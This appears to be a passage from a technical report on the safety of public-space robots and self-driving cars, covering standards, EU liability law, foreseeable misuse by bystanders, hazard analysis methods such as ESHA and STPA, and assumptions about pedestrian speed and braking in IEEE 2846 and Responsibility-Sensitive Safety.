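Standards for particular machines can help a developer foresee some hazards. ISO 13482:2014 covers personal care robots, including those that carry things or people. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard argue that the standard cannot guarantee people's safety in public places because it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, and rests on the implicit assumption that homes and offices have the same hazards as public spaces.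 They identify three additional factors in public spaces: crowds, social norms (including how close people expect to stand to each other) and misbehaviour.

In a dense crowd, a robot cannot avoid touching people, and it may need to touch them to move with the flow. *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (2021), a companion paper by the same researchers, shows how little is settled about the effects of such contact. Research on robot arms suggests that any robot heavier than 16 kilograms should slow almost to a stop near people. But in collision tests with child-sized dummies, robots of 80 to 200 kilograms moving at up to 1.66 metres per second had a low probability of causing minor or moderate injuries.

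A robot's attempt to follow social norms can start an accident. In a hypothetical scenario from Salvini and colleagues, a humanoid robot politely touches a woman's shoulder to ask her to let it pass. She spins round and knocks it off balance, and it throws out its arms to steady itself and hits someone. It then topples towards a robotic wheelchair, which lurches out of the way and rolls over an elderly person's foot. A developer who listed only the ways people might misuse the robot would miss this scenario, because the woman did nothing wrong.

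ISO is replacing the standard with one for service robots generally. It registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 and still listed it at that stage in mid-2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), shows the main changes. It removes the clauses on robots that carry people, expands those on wearable robots, and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. It also has clauses on collisions, making people aware of the robot and preventing unauthorised use, all of which could help the public. But none of its clause headings mentions crowds, social norms or misbehaviour.

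The draft excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour and some self-driving cargo carriers that another standard covers. It also has no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so a developer whose delivery robot has to cross a road will need to find those requirements elsewhere.

Even where the draft applies, it concentrates on users. It requires designers who take approach speeds from ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 metres per second in the first section, to consider whether the figures suit the robot's "intended users", especially elderly people and children. A child who runs at a delivery robot outside a school is not an intended user. The draft also defines allowed contact as any contact the manufacturer permits, but a commuter squeezed against a robot on a station platform does not know which contact is permitted.

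### Liability and the AI Act

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless and the injured person was not a user. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The directive's introductory text adds that this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and gives the behaviour of children as an example.

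A manufacturer does not owe a victim less because a stranger helped cause the harm. Suppose a teenager shoves a robot, and it falls on a pensioner because its base is defectively narrow. The pensioner can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover some of it from the teenager. If the teenager is also hurt, a court may reduce his claim because he was at fault. If the robot is as stable as people are entitled to expect, it is not defective, and the manufacturer owes nothing under the directive.

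The AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt. Developers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as of the intended purpose, and consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the amended text before planning around either set. A shop's chatbot would probably not be high-risk, even if customers can persuade it to give discounts.

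### Children who hit a robot

Researchers placed a social robot in a shopping mall hallway, where some children insulted it, repeatedly blocked its path, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Over 13 days they obtained valid interviews with 23 children who had seriously abused the robot. Most had done it because they were curious how the robot would react or enjoyed the abuse, and most considered the robot human-like. About half believed that it could perceive what they were doing.

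By ISO's definition, what these children did looks like reasonably foreseeable misuse, if hitting a robot counts as using it. It was not a use error, because they meant to hit the robot and it responded much as they hoped. A technical paper from the automation company Omron suggests how to check whether misuse is reasonably foreseeable. It attributes most of the factory accidents it considers to reasonably foreseeable behaviour. But when a worker deliberately tampers with a robot's sensor, which saves no time or effort, Omron says the analyst has to examine the motive. Kicking a robot saves a child no effort either, and the motive found in the interviews was curiosity, one of the most common motives among children.

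The guidance from CEN and CENELEC gives a less certain answer. A six-year-old who kicks the robot to see what it does is arguably acting in good faith, while an older child who enjoys hurting it probably is not. Their kicks could do the same damage, so the distinction does little to help an engineer decide how wide to make the base. The guidance does say that the assessment should take account of vulnerable people.

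The kicking is deliberate, but a developer can call it abnormal use only after running out of reasonable changes to the interface. The interviews suggest one such change. If children hit the robot to see how it reacts, crying out or waving its arms rewards them, and a duller reaction might put them off. The robot's appearance matters too. In another scenario from Salvini and colleagues, children drawn to a humanoid robot poke it until it loses its balance. Even if none of these changes worked, the developer would have to consider measures outside the interface, such as a lower centre of gravity.

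The interviews are good evidence of why children abuse a robot, but they can't show how often children do it, because the researchers interviewed only children who had abused one. A developer who needs a rate, as in the calculation about the attendant, also has to count the children who walk past without abusing the robot.

### Does one report make a misuse foreseeable?

After an incident becomes public, it is tempting to say that every developer should have expected the next one. The argument for this has four premises:

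1. The report shows that a person misused a machine in a particular way.
2. If one person has done it, it is readily predictable that others will.
3. Every developer can be expected to know about the report.
4. What people do to one machine, they will do to other developers' machines.

If all four hold, the misuse is reasonably foreseeable for everyone from then on.

Reports can be wrong about what people did. Accounts differ on whether people moved the barricades at the Denver farmers' market or the Waymo drove around them. If the car drove around them, it was at fault and there was no misuse to foresee. Other developers would be sensible to test both versions, but these accounts alone do not establish that people move barricades in front of driverless cars.

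The inference from one person's behaviour to other people's is the weakest step. The thirty attacks that Waymo attributes to the man in Denver show that he is persistent, but they are little evidence of how many other people would do the same. Motive is a better guide than the number of incidents. One report of a child kicking a robot out of curiosity should lead a developer to expect more, because most children are curious, whereas one report of an attack by a sacked employee with a grudge is much weaker evidence that others will follow. Publicity can also make repetition more likely, since a video of a trapped robotaxi shows viewers how to trap one.

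Whether a developer should know about a report depends on where it is. CEN and CENELEC tell standards writers to use accident information and experience with the same or similar products, and a competent developer would do the same. That covers published accidents, but many reports stay in company files. A company has to answer for what is in its own incident log, and because the British test is objective, a company that keeps no log has to answer for what it would have learned from a proper one.

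Whether the misuse carries over to other machines depends on how we describe it. "Trapping a Waymo with orange cones" covers only one company's cars, while "people interfere with robots" is too vague for an engineer to design against. A description is useful if it helps an engineer choose a precaution. "Using a machine's own avoidance rules to hold it in place" applies to any robot that refuses to cross a marked line, and one possible precaution is to let remote staff override the rule. The cone trick would not work on a robot that ignores cones, although someone could still stand in its way.

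According to the European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation, the European Commission considers past harm from foreseeable misuse when it decides whether to add a whole category of machinery to a special list in the regulation, or remove one. It also considers other evidence about how likely and how severe injuries are.

So one report is enough to make a misuse foreseeable if it is accurate and accessible, the motive is common, and the developer's machine has the weakness that the person exploited. Many reports of children and hurried pedestrians will meet these conditions. The developer must then address the misuse in its safety argument, though it need only take precautions that are reasonably practicable. A developer may also have to expect behaviour that nobody has reported. When the shop in the earlier example first puts the robot on the floor, it should already expect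 a parent to sit a toddler in the tray.

A report can also affect machines already in service. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court normally judges a product by the safety people could expect when it went on the market. But if the manufacturer can still update the software, the product remains under its control, and the court uses the date that control ends instead. Suppose a company sells a robot in January 2027, and in March newspapers report a new way of tipping it over. If a software update would prevent this and the company never sends one, the company will find it hard to argue in June that the trick was unknown when it sold the robot.

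## Finding hazards that come from people outside the task

Engineers do hazard analysis early in a design, often before building anything, to list the ways the system could lead to harm. They usually start from the system's job and ask what could go wrong at each step. A delivery robot, for example, has to carry the groceries, drive to the address and unlock its lid for the customer. The developer also has to foresee a child who stands in front of the robot to see what it will do, but she isn't part of any of those steps.

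### What the robot waiter's task list left out

Dogramadzi and colleagues ran into this problem at Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011, when they analysed a design for a robot waiter. They wanted to find hazards to add to the list in ISO 13482, then a draft standard for personal care robots. They divided the robot's job into tasks: wait for a customer, take the order, fetch the drink from the bar, deliver it and ask whether everything is all right. They also allowed for a few setbacks, such as a customer who leaves before the drink arrives.

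They then went through the tasks with guidewords, which are standard prompts for imagining failures. The best-known guidewords come from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a chemical industry method. A HAZOP team considers something that flows through a plant, such as the liquid in a pipe, and asks what would happen if there were none, more or less of it, or if it ran in reverse or arrived early or late. The Bristol team used SHARD, a later set from the University of York for computer systems. Its six words are omission (the robot fails to do something), commission (it does something when it shouldn't), early, late, coarse (it uses an impossible value) and subtle (it uses a wrong value that looks plausible).

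When the team applied the guideword "omission" to picking up a drink, they identified an arm that fails to move, which delays the drink but hurts nobody. They also considered an arm that hits the bar, and added a requirement for proximity sensors. The guidewords worked well for faults inside the robot.

Over six sessions, though, the discussion kept drifting away from them. The team couldn't judge how serious a failure was without knowing what the robot might run into. A robot that crosses the room too fast might hit a chair or a child, and the guidewords did not prompt anyone to think about which. The team mentioned only outside things that were already in the task list, such as the customer and the bar.

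The team therefore separated mission interactions, which a robot needs for its job, from non-mission interactions. Non-mission interactions are encounters that the developer can foresee but doesn't expect often, and the robot has to get through them without causing harm. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) gives examples for a café, including holes in the floor, guide dogs, and children who aren't there to order drinks.

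Dogramadzi and colleagues thought that non-mission tasks might make up most of what an autonomous robot must be able to do. They based this on their discussions rather than a count, but it is plausible for a delivery robot, which has one customer per delivery and meets everyone else on the way. Older automatic machines mostly didn't need to handle such tasks. On a driverless railway, for instance, the builders keep other things off the track, and staff deal with whatever gets through.

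Customers as well as bystanders can create non-mission interactions, for example by sitting a toddler in a shop robot's tray. Some missions also involve bystanders, as when a security robot watches people who never chose to meet it. A developer who thoroughly analyses how customers use the robot for its task, then adds a page on bystanders, could therefore miss hazards like the toddler in the tray.

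Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in published analyses of two other robots, one that helps people stand up and walk and a therapeutic one for disabled children. Neither analysis covered hazards outside the robot's set tasks. They warn that a tidy set of guidewords can mislead a manufacturer into thinking its hazard list is complete.

### Starting from the surroundings

Their alternative, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), starts with the place where the robot will work. Analysts do it before the usual analysis of the robot's own faults.

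They first list what the robot could meet, in three classes. Environmental features are the fixed background, including types of area, floor surfaces, doors, lighting and weather. Obstacles and simple objects have no purpose of their own, and ESHA sorts them by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes. It then divides volumes into fixed, movable and moving ones. Agents move with a purpose, and are automatic machines, autonomous systems (such as other robots), animals or humans.

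The longest list in the paper comes from a master's student who applied ESHA to a robot that guides elderly people round a care home. It includes full-height mirrors, spilt marbles, pet rabbits and people on stretchers. Wheelchairs appear three times: as wheeled objects, with people in them, and as semi-autonomous machines. A robot may nudge an empty wheelchair aside, but not an occupied one.

The analysts then fill in a worksheet, with a reference number for each row and six more columns:

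- the object
- the normal interaction between it and the robot
- the type of failure
- the details of the failure
- the consequence
- the safety measures

In a trial on a search-and-rescue robot, the failure types included "failure to interact", "too little interaction" and "too much interaction". One row of the table covered the edge of a vertical drop. The robot would normally avoid the edge, but if it failed to, it could drive over and injure people below. The measures against this ranged from sensors mounted high on the robot to hooks on its back that would catch the edge.

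The student sorted safety measures into three kinds, which were features that make the robot inherently safer, protective devices, and instructions to users. For a staircase, the instructions included training users to notice that the robot can't climb stairs. A care home could train its residents this way, but a delivery company can't train everyone on a pavement, so it has to rely on inherently safer features and protective devices.

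### How the trials went

Dogramadzi and colleagues first had other people try ESHA at a workshop in September 2011. In less than two hours, four participants produced many safety requirements for the robot waiter. However, they needed help from the researchers and ignored the column for failure details, which they found hard to fill in. One session became "a little chaotic" because people did not finish one row before starting the next.

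The search-and-rescue group said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed. But none of the researchers knew enough about search and rescue to be confident in the list of hazards. The care-home list has a similar weakness, because the student brainstormed it without surveying a care home. Dogramadzi and colleagues say this would not be good enough for a commercial product.

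Harper and Caleb-Solly report that people at later workshops were also generally positive about the method, though most were robotics researchers and students rather than safety engineers. This is fair evidence that people find it helpful, but it does not show how many hazards participants missed, because nobody compared their lists with what happened when a robot went into service.

The most useful lesson for a developer is to visit the place more than once, at different times of day, because someone who surveys a shopping street at eleven in the morning may not see any schoolchildren.

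### A complete list can still leave out behaviour

Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that their main classes must cover everything around a robot, because each thing is either background or an object, and each moving object either has a purpose or doesn't.

The categories do cover the whole world, but so do "children" and "everything that isn't a child". A complete set of categories has a place for whatever the robot meets, but the analyst still has to think of it. The category "humans", for example, contains no information about what humans will do. The student knew from ordinary life that children might play with the robot, and wrote that down. Another analyst might have written only "visitors", and the classification would have been just as complete.

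The Bristol researchers accept that this part depends on the analysts. They expect that ESHA can only support a claim that designers took every reasonable step if the robot is fairly simple, with few tasks and predictable surroundings. As tasks and places multiply, finding every interaction by hand becomes too much work, and this is probably already true for a busy pavement.

Harper, who helped to develop ESHA, later conceded with Caleb-Solly that its guidewords lack "any objective proof of completeness". They propose rebuilding the scheme on a formal ontology, a logically organised account of the kinds of thing that exist. They expect gaps to reappear when analysts apply the new scheme to real places, but analysts would know where those gaps are. Gaps would reappear because even a short list of junctions, bends and straight sections can combine into endless different roads.

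One of their proposed additions is boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road. This would help with the case of the man in Denver, because the original scheme describes a traffic cone only as a small object that something could push. It does not record that a row of cones closes a lane, which is the fact he exploited.

No classification can predict what a person will do. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1 Identifying hazards* accepts that nobody can prove a hazard list complete, and asks developers to show sufficient confidence in the list instead.

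### Accidents as failures of control

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from how people and machines control each other. In the theory behind it, an accident is a failure to keep the system within safe limits, so an accident can happen even when every component works. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out four steps in the *STPA Handbook*.

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. "The robot is too close to a person" becomes "the robot must keep its distance from people".
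2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can direct what. A controller sends control actions to the thing it controls and gets feedback from it. It also has a process model, meaning its picture of the current situation. A driver's process model is wrong if he thinks the car is in park when it is in reverse.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the handbook's four kinds: the controller doesn't act and this leads to a hazard; it acts and this leads to a hazard; it acts too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or carries on too long.
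4. They work out why each of these might happen. Common reasons are a wrong process model and missing or late feedback. They also look for cases where the controller acts safely but the system doesn't respond as it should.

The handbook recommends drawing the system boundary around the parts the designers have some control over, which would leave pedestrians outside. A diagram of causes in *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes an "unidentified or out-of-range disturbance" acting on the thing under control. A child in front of a robot would fit there, but unlike the disturbances described in an earlier section, a child reacts to the machine.

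### The bystander as a controller

An analyst can draw the child as a controller instead. She can make the robot stop, watches how it responds, and decides what to do next based on what she thinks it is doing.

The child can be shown as a controller because the safe-stop rule gives her the power to stop the robot, whether or not anyone intended it. One reasonable objection is that control actions stand for purposeful decisions and responsibility in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, and the child has no responsibility for the robot. STPA diagrams also place controllers above whatever they have authority over. But the handbook says that a control structure "does not assume obedience", so the diagram shows only what she can do. The risk comes when analysts assign each controller its responsibilities, as they normally do next, and they should leave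 hers blank.

Treating a bystander as a controller with a mistaken understanding of the situation, rather than as a disturbance, gives the developer more possible precautions. Besides making the robot better at withstanding her actions, the developer can try to correct her understanding, for instance by having the robot ask her to let it pass.

Guidewords can help to find the mistaken pictures. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024), a method for finding ethical problems with home robots, applies them to the difference between what a user expects and what the robot does. For a robot that offers lonely people a video call, participants used "more" to identify seven hazards, including that users might start to doubt their own feelings. The evidence is thin, since the five participants were the researchers themselves, but the same guidewords can be applied to the child. For example, "never"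 covers a greeting that she expects but doesn't get, and she may stay in front of the robot waiting for it.

Recent uses of STPA come close to this but don't cover bystanders. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays, which staff can't do because of the radiation. A patient would use the robot about once every three years, so she would be unlikely to become skilled with it. The researchers used SHARD to find technical and procedural faults and STPA to find unsafe actions during use. Many of the hazards came from poor timing, premature actions and misunderstandings of what the robot was doing, without any component failing. The researchers changed the requirements so that safety depended less on people acting at the right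 time and understanding the robot correctly.

That result probably also applies to pavements, where people know even less about the robot, but the safeguards carry over less well. A radiographer explains the procedure, asks for consent and supervises throughout. The patient can halt the robot by saying "stop", and the radiographer is there to deal with what follows, whereas a child may halt a delivery robot when there is no member of staff within a kilometre.

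*The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) also applied STPA to a user, in this case a person who receives medicine from a robot. For AI services, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) allows controllers to be people, teams, computer programs or agents built on language models. An analyst could therefore model both a customer who tells an AI agent to place an order and a stranger whose email the agent acts on as controllers.

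### A child, a robot and a kerb ramp

Suppose a delivery robot has crossed a side street and is halfway up the kerb ramp. A seven-year-old steps in front of it and looks into its camera, and the robot stops. A woman in a wheelchair is crossing behind it, and the ramp is her only way off the road.

Suppose she will reach the ramp in 6 seconds and the lights will let the traffic go in 15. She needs 4 seconds to climb the ramp, and the robot needs 3 seconds to clear it first, so something has to end the robot's stop within 8 seconds.

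An analysis based on the robot's task would probably treat this like the waiter's arm that fails to move, because the groceries are late and nobody is hurt. A narrow definition of harm could have the same effect. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) explains that the delivery-robot company Serve Robotics considers how energy passes into a person's body, through collisions, heat, electricity or chemicals. A robot standing still on a ramp passes no energy to anyone, but somebody else's car could hit the woman. Streeter's examples of lower-severity situations include a robot that recognises it can't proceed, which a remote supervisor guides without escalating the incident. This is sensible for most stuck robots, but here the supervisor would have to notice the ramp and the woman within seconds.

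ESHA does better, because a survey of the street would list kerb ramps, children and people in wheelchairs. Three rows of the worksheet might look like this:

| Object | Normal interaction | Failure type | Failure details | Consequence | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb ramp | Robot drives up it | Too much interaction | Robot stays on it | Others can't use it | Don't start up the ramp until the top is clear |
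| Child | Robot passes at a distance | Too much interaction | Child stands in front | Robot can't move | Ask the child to step aside |
| Person in a wheelchair | Robot leaves her room | Failure to interact | Robot doesn't detect her behind it | She can't get past | Add sensors that face backwards |

These measures are useful, especially the first. But each row of the worksheet deals with one object, and the danger comes from all three together. A good analyst might notice this, though the worksheet doesn't prompt for it. Checking every combination would take too long, since a list of 60 objects contains 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge that such combinations may limit how practical ESHA is.

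STPA avoids this by starting from the harm. If the loss is injury to anyone, one hazard is that the robot occupies the only step-free way off a road while somebody needs it. This hazard covers the combination, whoever stopped the robot. The analyst can then examine the child's control action of standing in front of the robot.

| Kind of unsafe control action | What happens |
|---|---|
| She doesn't do it | No hazard, as long as the robot can stop without her |
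| She does it | The robot stops on the ramp while the woman is crossing |
| She does it too early, too late or out of order | She steps in a second before the robot reaches the pavement |
| She stops too soon or carries on too long | She stays until the traffic starts, or steps aside as the woman squeezes past and the robot sets off |

The three ESHA rows did not contain the hazard of the robot setting off beside the wheelchair. The first kind of unsafe control action also gives a test for reliance on strangers. Suppose the robot has broken down on the ramp and the control action is a passer-by pushing it clear. If a hazard results when nobody pushes it, the developer is relying on passers-by to help.

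The next step is to find out why these things might happen. The child may think the robot has stopped to play, and may not have seen the woman. The woman may have set off expecting the moving robot to be gone by the time she arrived. The supervisor may have received a routine alert about a pedestrian. None of them has been careless. The developer could have the robot tell the child that someone needs to get past, show people behind it that it has stopped, and mark any alert from a ramp as urgent.

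The robot can also be wrong about its situation. To find hazards of this kind, Osborne and colleagues list every combination of what is true, what the robot has registered and what it then does. In one of their examples, an office robot can carry on, slow down, take another route or stop and wait. With one true-or-false fact, such as whether the robot is on a ramp, there are 16 combinations, and with two there are 64. The combination that matters here is a robot that is on a ramp, has not registered it, and stops to wait. The method deals well with the robot's decisions, but it treats the child as a fact about the surroundings, so it won't reveal that she is waiting for a greeting.

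STPA's main weakness is that it covers only the controllers that someone thought to include in the diagram. If the diagram shows only the robot, the customer and the remote supervisor, the analyst can fill in every table correctly and never mention a child or a ramp. The handbook counts any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, but its examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators, so pedestrians would have to come under the "etc." that follows.

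It therefore makes sense to do ESHA first, to find out who and what is on the street, and then use STPA to work out how they could combine to cause harm. The analysis may also reveal other controllers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) includes government regulation among them. A city could, for example, forbid robots to wait on ramps.

### Listing effects instead of motives

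Neither method can determine how long the child will stay. Developers often respond that the public is unpredictable, but no robot would be safe enough to use if that meant anything could happen. It is more practical for the analyst to stop trying to predict people's reasons and list the effects that the system has to tolerate. The child, a dog, a fallen bicycle and a prankster can all hold a robot on a ramp, so they share one entry: something stops the robot from moving forward while it is on a ramp.

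This makes the list manageable, because people have many reasons for what they do but only a few ways to affect a robot. They can act on its body, load, sensors or communication links. Harper and Caleb-Solly explain that the original ESHA guidewords came from a similar idea, that in an open environment the robot's own boundary was the only one from which anyone could derive a complete description.

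| Effect on the robot | By accident or in play | To interfere | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something blocks its way | A child looks into its camera | A driver parks in front of it | Wait where it leaves the ramp free |
| Something moves it | A passer-by lifts it over a kerb | Teenagers carry it away | Stop its wheels and alert the operator |
| Something covers its sensors | Wet leaves stick to them | Someone tapes over them | Stay still and alert the operator |
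| Something looks like a signal | A builder leaves cones behind | A man sets out cones to trap it | Ask remote staff to check |

The responses can conflict. A robot should stay still when its sensors are covered and move off when it is on a ramp, but it can't do both if leaves stick to its sensors while it is on the ramp. The analyst has to look for such conflicts and decide which response takes priority, or give the decision to remote staff.

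A list of effects also leaves out people who don't affect the robot. The woman in the wheelchair isn't blocking, moving or covering anything, and a robot with no rear-facing sensors would behave the same if she weren't there. The analyst therefore has to ask whom each response in the last column could hurt, because waiting is dangerous to the woman even though it is harmless to the child.

Motives still matter for estimating how often people will do something and what would discourage them. The list also needs limits, because no robot can withstand every push, and setting those limits requires evidence about people.

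AI agents are harder to treat this way, because a customer can put almost anything into a message. The analyst would have to describe the effect by what the agent does, such as accepting a price below cost, instead of by what the customer wrote.

The robot would prevent most blockages by waiting until the top of the ramp is clear before climbing. This would not help if the child steps in when the robot is already halfway up, and the robot can't safely reverse because the woman is behind it. If remote staff can't reliably end the stop within 8 seconds, the developer could send the robot across at a junction with a second ramp, so that the woman has another way off the road however long the child stays.

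## Setting limits on what people are assumed to do

After listing what people might do to a machine, a developer has to decide how extreme a version of each action to design for. No car can brake in time for every pedestrian, however fast they step out. Someone therefore has to set a maximum speed at which pedestrians are assumed to move, and the safety argument depends on that number.

Developers can account for people's behaviour in three ways. They can state a limit, such as a top walking speed, and show that the machine is safe for everyone who stays within it. They can plan for the worst that anyone could physically do. Or they can predict statistically what people are likely to do, and have the machine act on the prediction.

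### How much depends on one number

Suppose a car is driving along a street at speed v when a woman steps off the pavement. She reaches the car's path after a time te. The car reacts after a time tr and then brakes at a rate a. For simplicity, we ignore the car's length and assume that it can't swerve.

The car can miss her in two ways. It can carry on and pass before she arrives, which works if it was no more than v × te from the crossing point when she stepped out. Or it can stop short of that point, which takes v × tr while it reacts and v²/2a while it brakes. The dangerous positions are those where the car is too far away to pass in time and too close to stop. There are none if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car would cover in te:

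v × tr + v²/2a ≤ v × te

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the highest safe speed:

v ≤ 2a(te − tr)

A car that keeps to this speed can always do one or the other, wherever it is when she steps out. The result also covers anyone who moves more slowly than assumed, because they reach the car's path later.

Now suppose the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after half a second, and the woman starts 1.5 metres from its path.

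| Assumed speed of the pedestrian | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.5 s | 43 km/h |
| 1.6 m/s | 0.94 s | 19 km/h |
| 2 m/s | 0.75 s | 11 km/h |
| 3 m/s or more | 0.5 s or less | None |

The mathematics is correct in every row, but assuming 1 metre per second instead of 2 lets the car drive up to four times as fast. Suppose the developer assumes 1 metre per second and the woman, hurrying for a bus, steps out at 2 when the car is 12 metres away. Even if the car brakes as soon as its half second is up, it will hit her at about 30 km/h.

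The developer can also change the car. If the person moves at 2 metres per second, cutting the car's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds raises its maximum passing speed from 11 to 19 km/h. With the 0.5-second reaction time, passing 3 metres away instead of 1.5 would allow 43 km/h, where the street is wide enough.

The formula treats every pedestrian on the pavement as if they were about to step into the road. No human driver slows to 11 km/h for every pedestrian, because nearly all of them stay on the pavement.

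### The numbers the standards leave open

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineers' professional association IEEE, defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers of self-driving cars must consider. In slides introducing the standard, IEEE (2022) asked whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to suddenly jump sideways into the road, or would rely on experience of how people behave.

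It covers seven common situations, including following another vehicle, meeting someone who is crossing the road, and approaching a junction where something blocks the view. For each, it names the quantities that need a limit. When a car follows another, the only quantity is how hard the vehicle in front can brake. For a pedestrian, who may be crossing against the lights, the quantities include her speed, how quickly she can change direction and how long she takes to respond. It gives the limits as symbols, and developers have to find the numbers.

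The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" helps them only partly. Behaviour qualifies if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". An engineer could check this more easily than ISO's "readily predictable human behaviour", but it doesn't specify how high the rate has to be, so it could cover both typical and extreme behaviour. In the research that IEEE reviewed, pedestrians at one type of crossing averaged 1.5 metres per second, while the fastest measured speed for someone running across a junction was 12.4 metres per second, roughly Usain Bolt's top speed.

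Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to find numerical values for these limits. They wrote software to analyse almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. It treated each car in turn as the self-driving one and measured what everyone around it did. They took the highest value in each situation as the limit. Among 1,464 cases of a pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing, the fastest pedestrian moved at 8.24 metres per second.

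With that number in the formula above, the car has no safe speed, because the pedestrian would cover the 1.5 metres before the car reacted. A maximum also depends on a single case, which could be a sprinting student or a tracking error. A developer could instead choose the speed that 99% of pedestrians stay below, but about 15 of the 1,464 would have exceeded it. The developer would have to justify leaving those people out on grounds other than the recordings.

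By early 2022, IEEE knew of only two numbers of this kind in regulations, and neither concerned pedestrians. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping treats braking harder than 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. Germany allows a self-driving car to operate on the assumption that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared.

IEEE has since added an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, which covers lane changes and more types of road user, according to its catalogue entry (IEEE, 2022). Early plans (IEEE, 2023) also included merging lanes and guidance on building complicated scenarios from simple ones, without prescribing how the self-driving car should behave in them. IEEE (2026) was selling the approved draft in May and planned to publish the formal version that summer.

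The companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025), deals more directly with the missing numbers. It helps developers work out which scenario and road users matter, decide which assumptions apply, update those assumptions as the scene changes, and choose and check values. Checking the values involves looking at how the car's safety model behaves with them, and it allows for different performance goals, so two companies could follow the guide and choose different pedestrian speeds.

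Following these documents does not make a car safe. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car that assumes the right walking speed can still fail to see the pedestrian. The group's eight active voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Uber and Nvidia, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. The members know the subject well, but pedestrians, who bear the risk if the limit is too low, have no vote.

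### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known method built on such limits comes from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway. If the cars around it all close in, it cannot prevent a crash, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash, rather than one that is never in a crash.

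Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A car must not hit the one in front or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way when others don't yield, and it must be careful where it can't see far. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a formula for the gap between two cars:

gap = v₁r + ½cr² + (v₁ + cr)²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂

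Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, r its reaction time, c the most it might accelerate before it reacts, and b₁ the rate at which it then brakes. The first three terms add up to the distance it travels before stopping. The last term is the distance the car in front travels if it starts at speed v₂ and brakes at b₂, the hardest braking the car behind has to allow for. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

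While the gap is larger than this, the car behind can drive in any way. Once the gap is too small, it must react within r and brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof takes these episodes one at a time and shows that each ends without a collision.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for r and, in metres per second squared, 2 for c, 4 for b₁ and 8 for b₂. If both cars are doing 50 km/h, the gap comes to about 18 metres. Using the German figure of 10 for b₂ increases it to 21 metres. If b₂ has no limit, the car behind has to treat every moving car as though it were standing still, and needs 30 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that option because traffic could not flow normally.

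The Aachen recordings show what happens if the limit is too low. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle in front never braked harder than about 2 metres per second squared, because nobody happened to need an emergency stop during those three hours. A developer who took this as the limit could let its car follow half a metre behind another at 50 km/h, since it would expect to brake twice as hard as the car in front. The same procedure therefore set the limit on pedestrian speed too high for a car to drive past and the limit on braking too low to be safe.

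Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are open about this dependence. If the front car brakes harder than b₂, their proof fails and there might be an accident. They think regulators should set the values, because the values determine what drivers, human or robotic, may assume about each other. That would keep the choice away from the company that gains from a low number.­

Hasuo describes the arrangement as a set of contracts. Each driver must follow the rules and may assume that the others will too. If everyone follows them, nobody crashes. He accepts that some human drivers won't comply, but thinks the rules are still useful because they identify who is liable after a crash.

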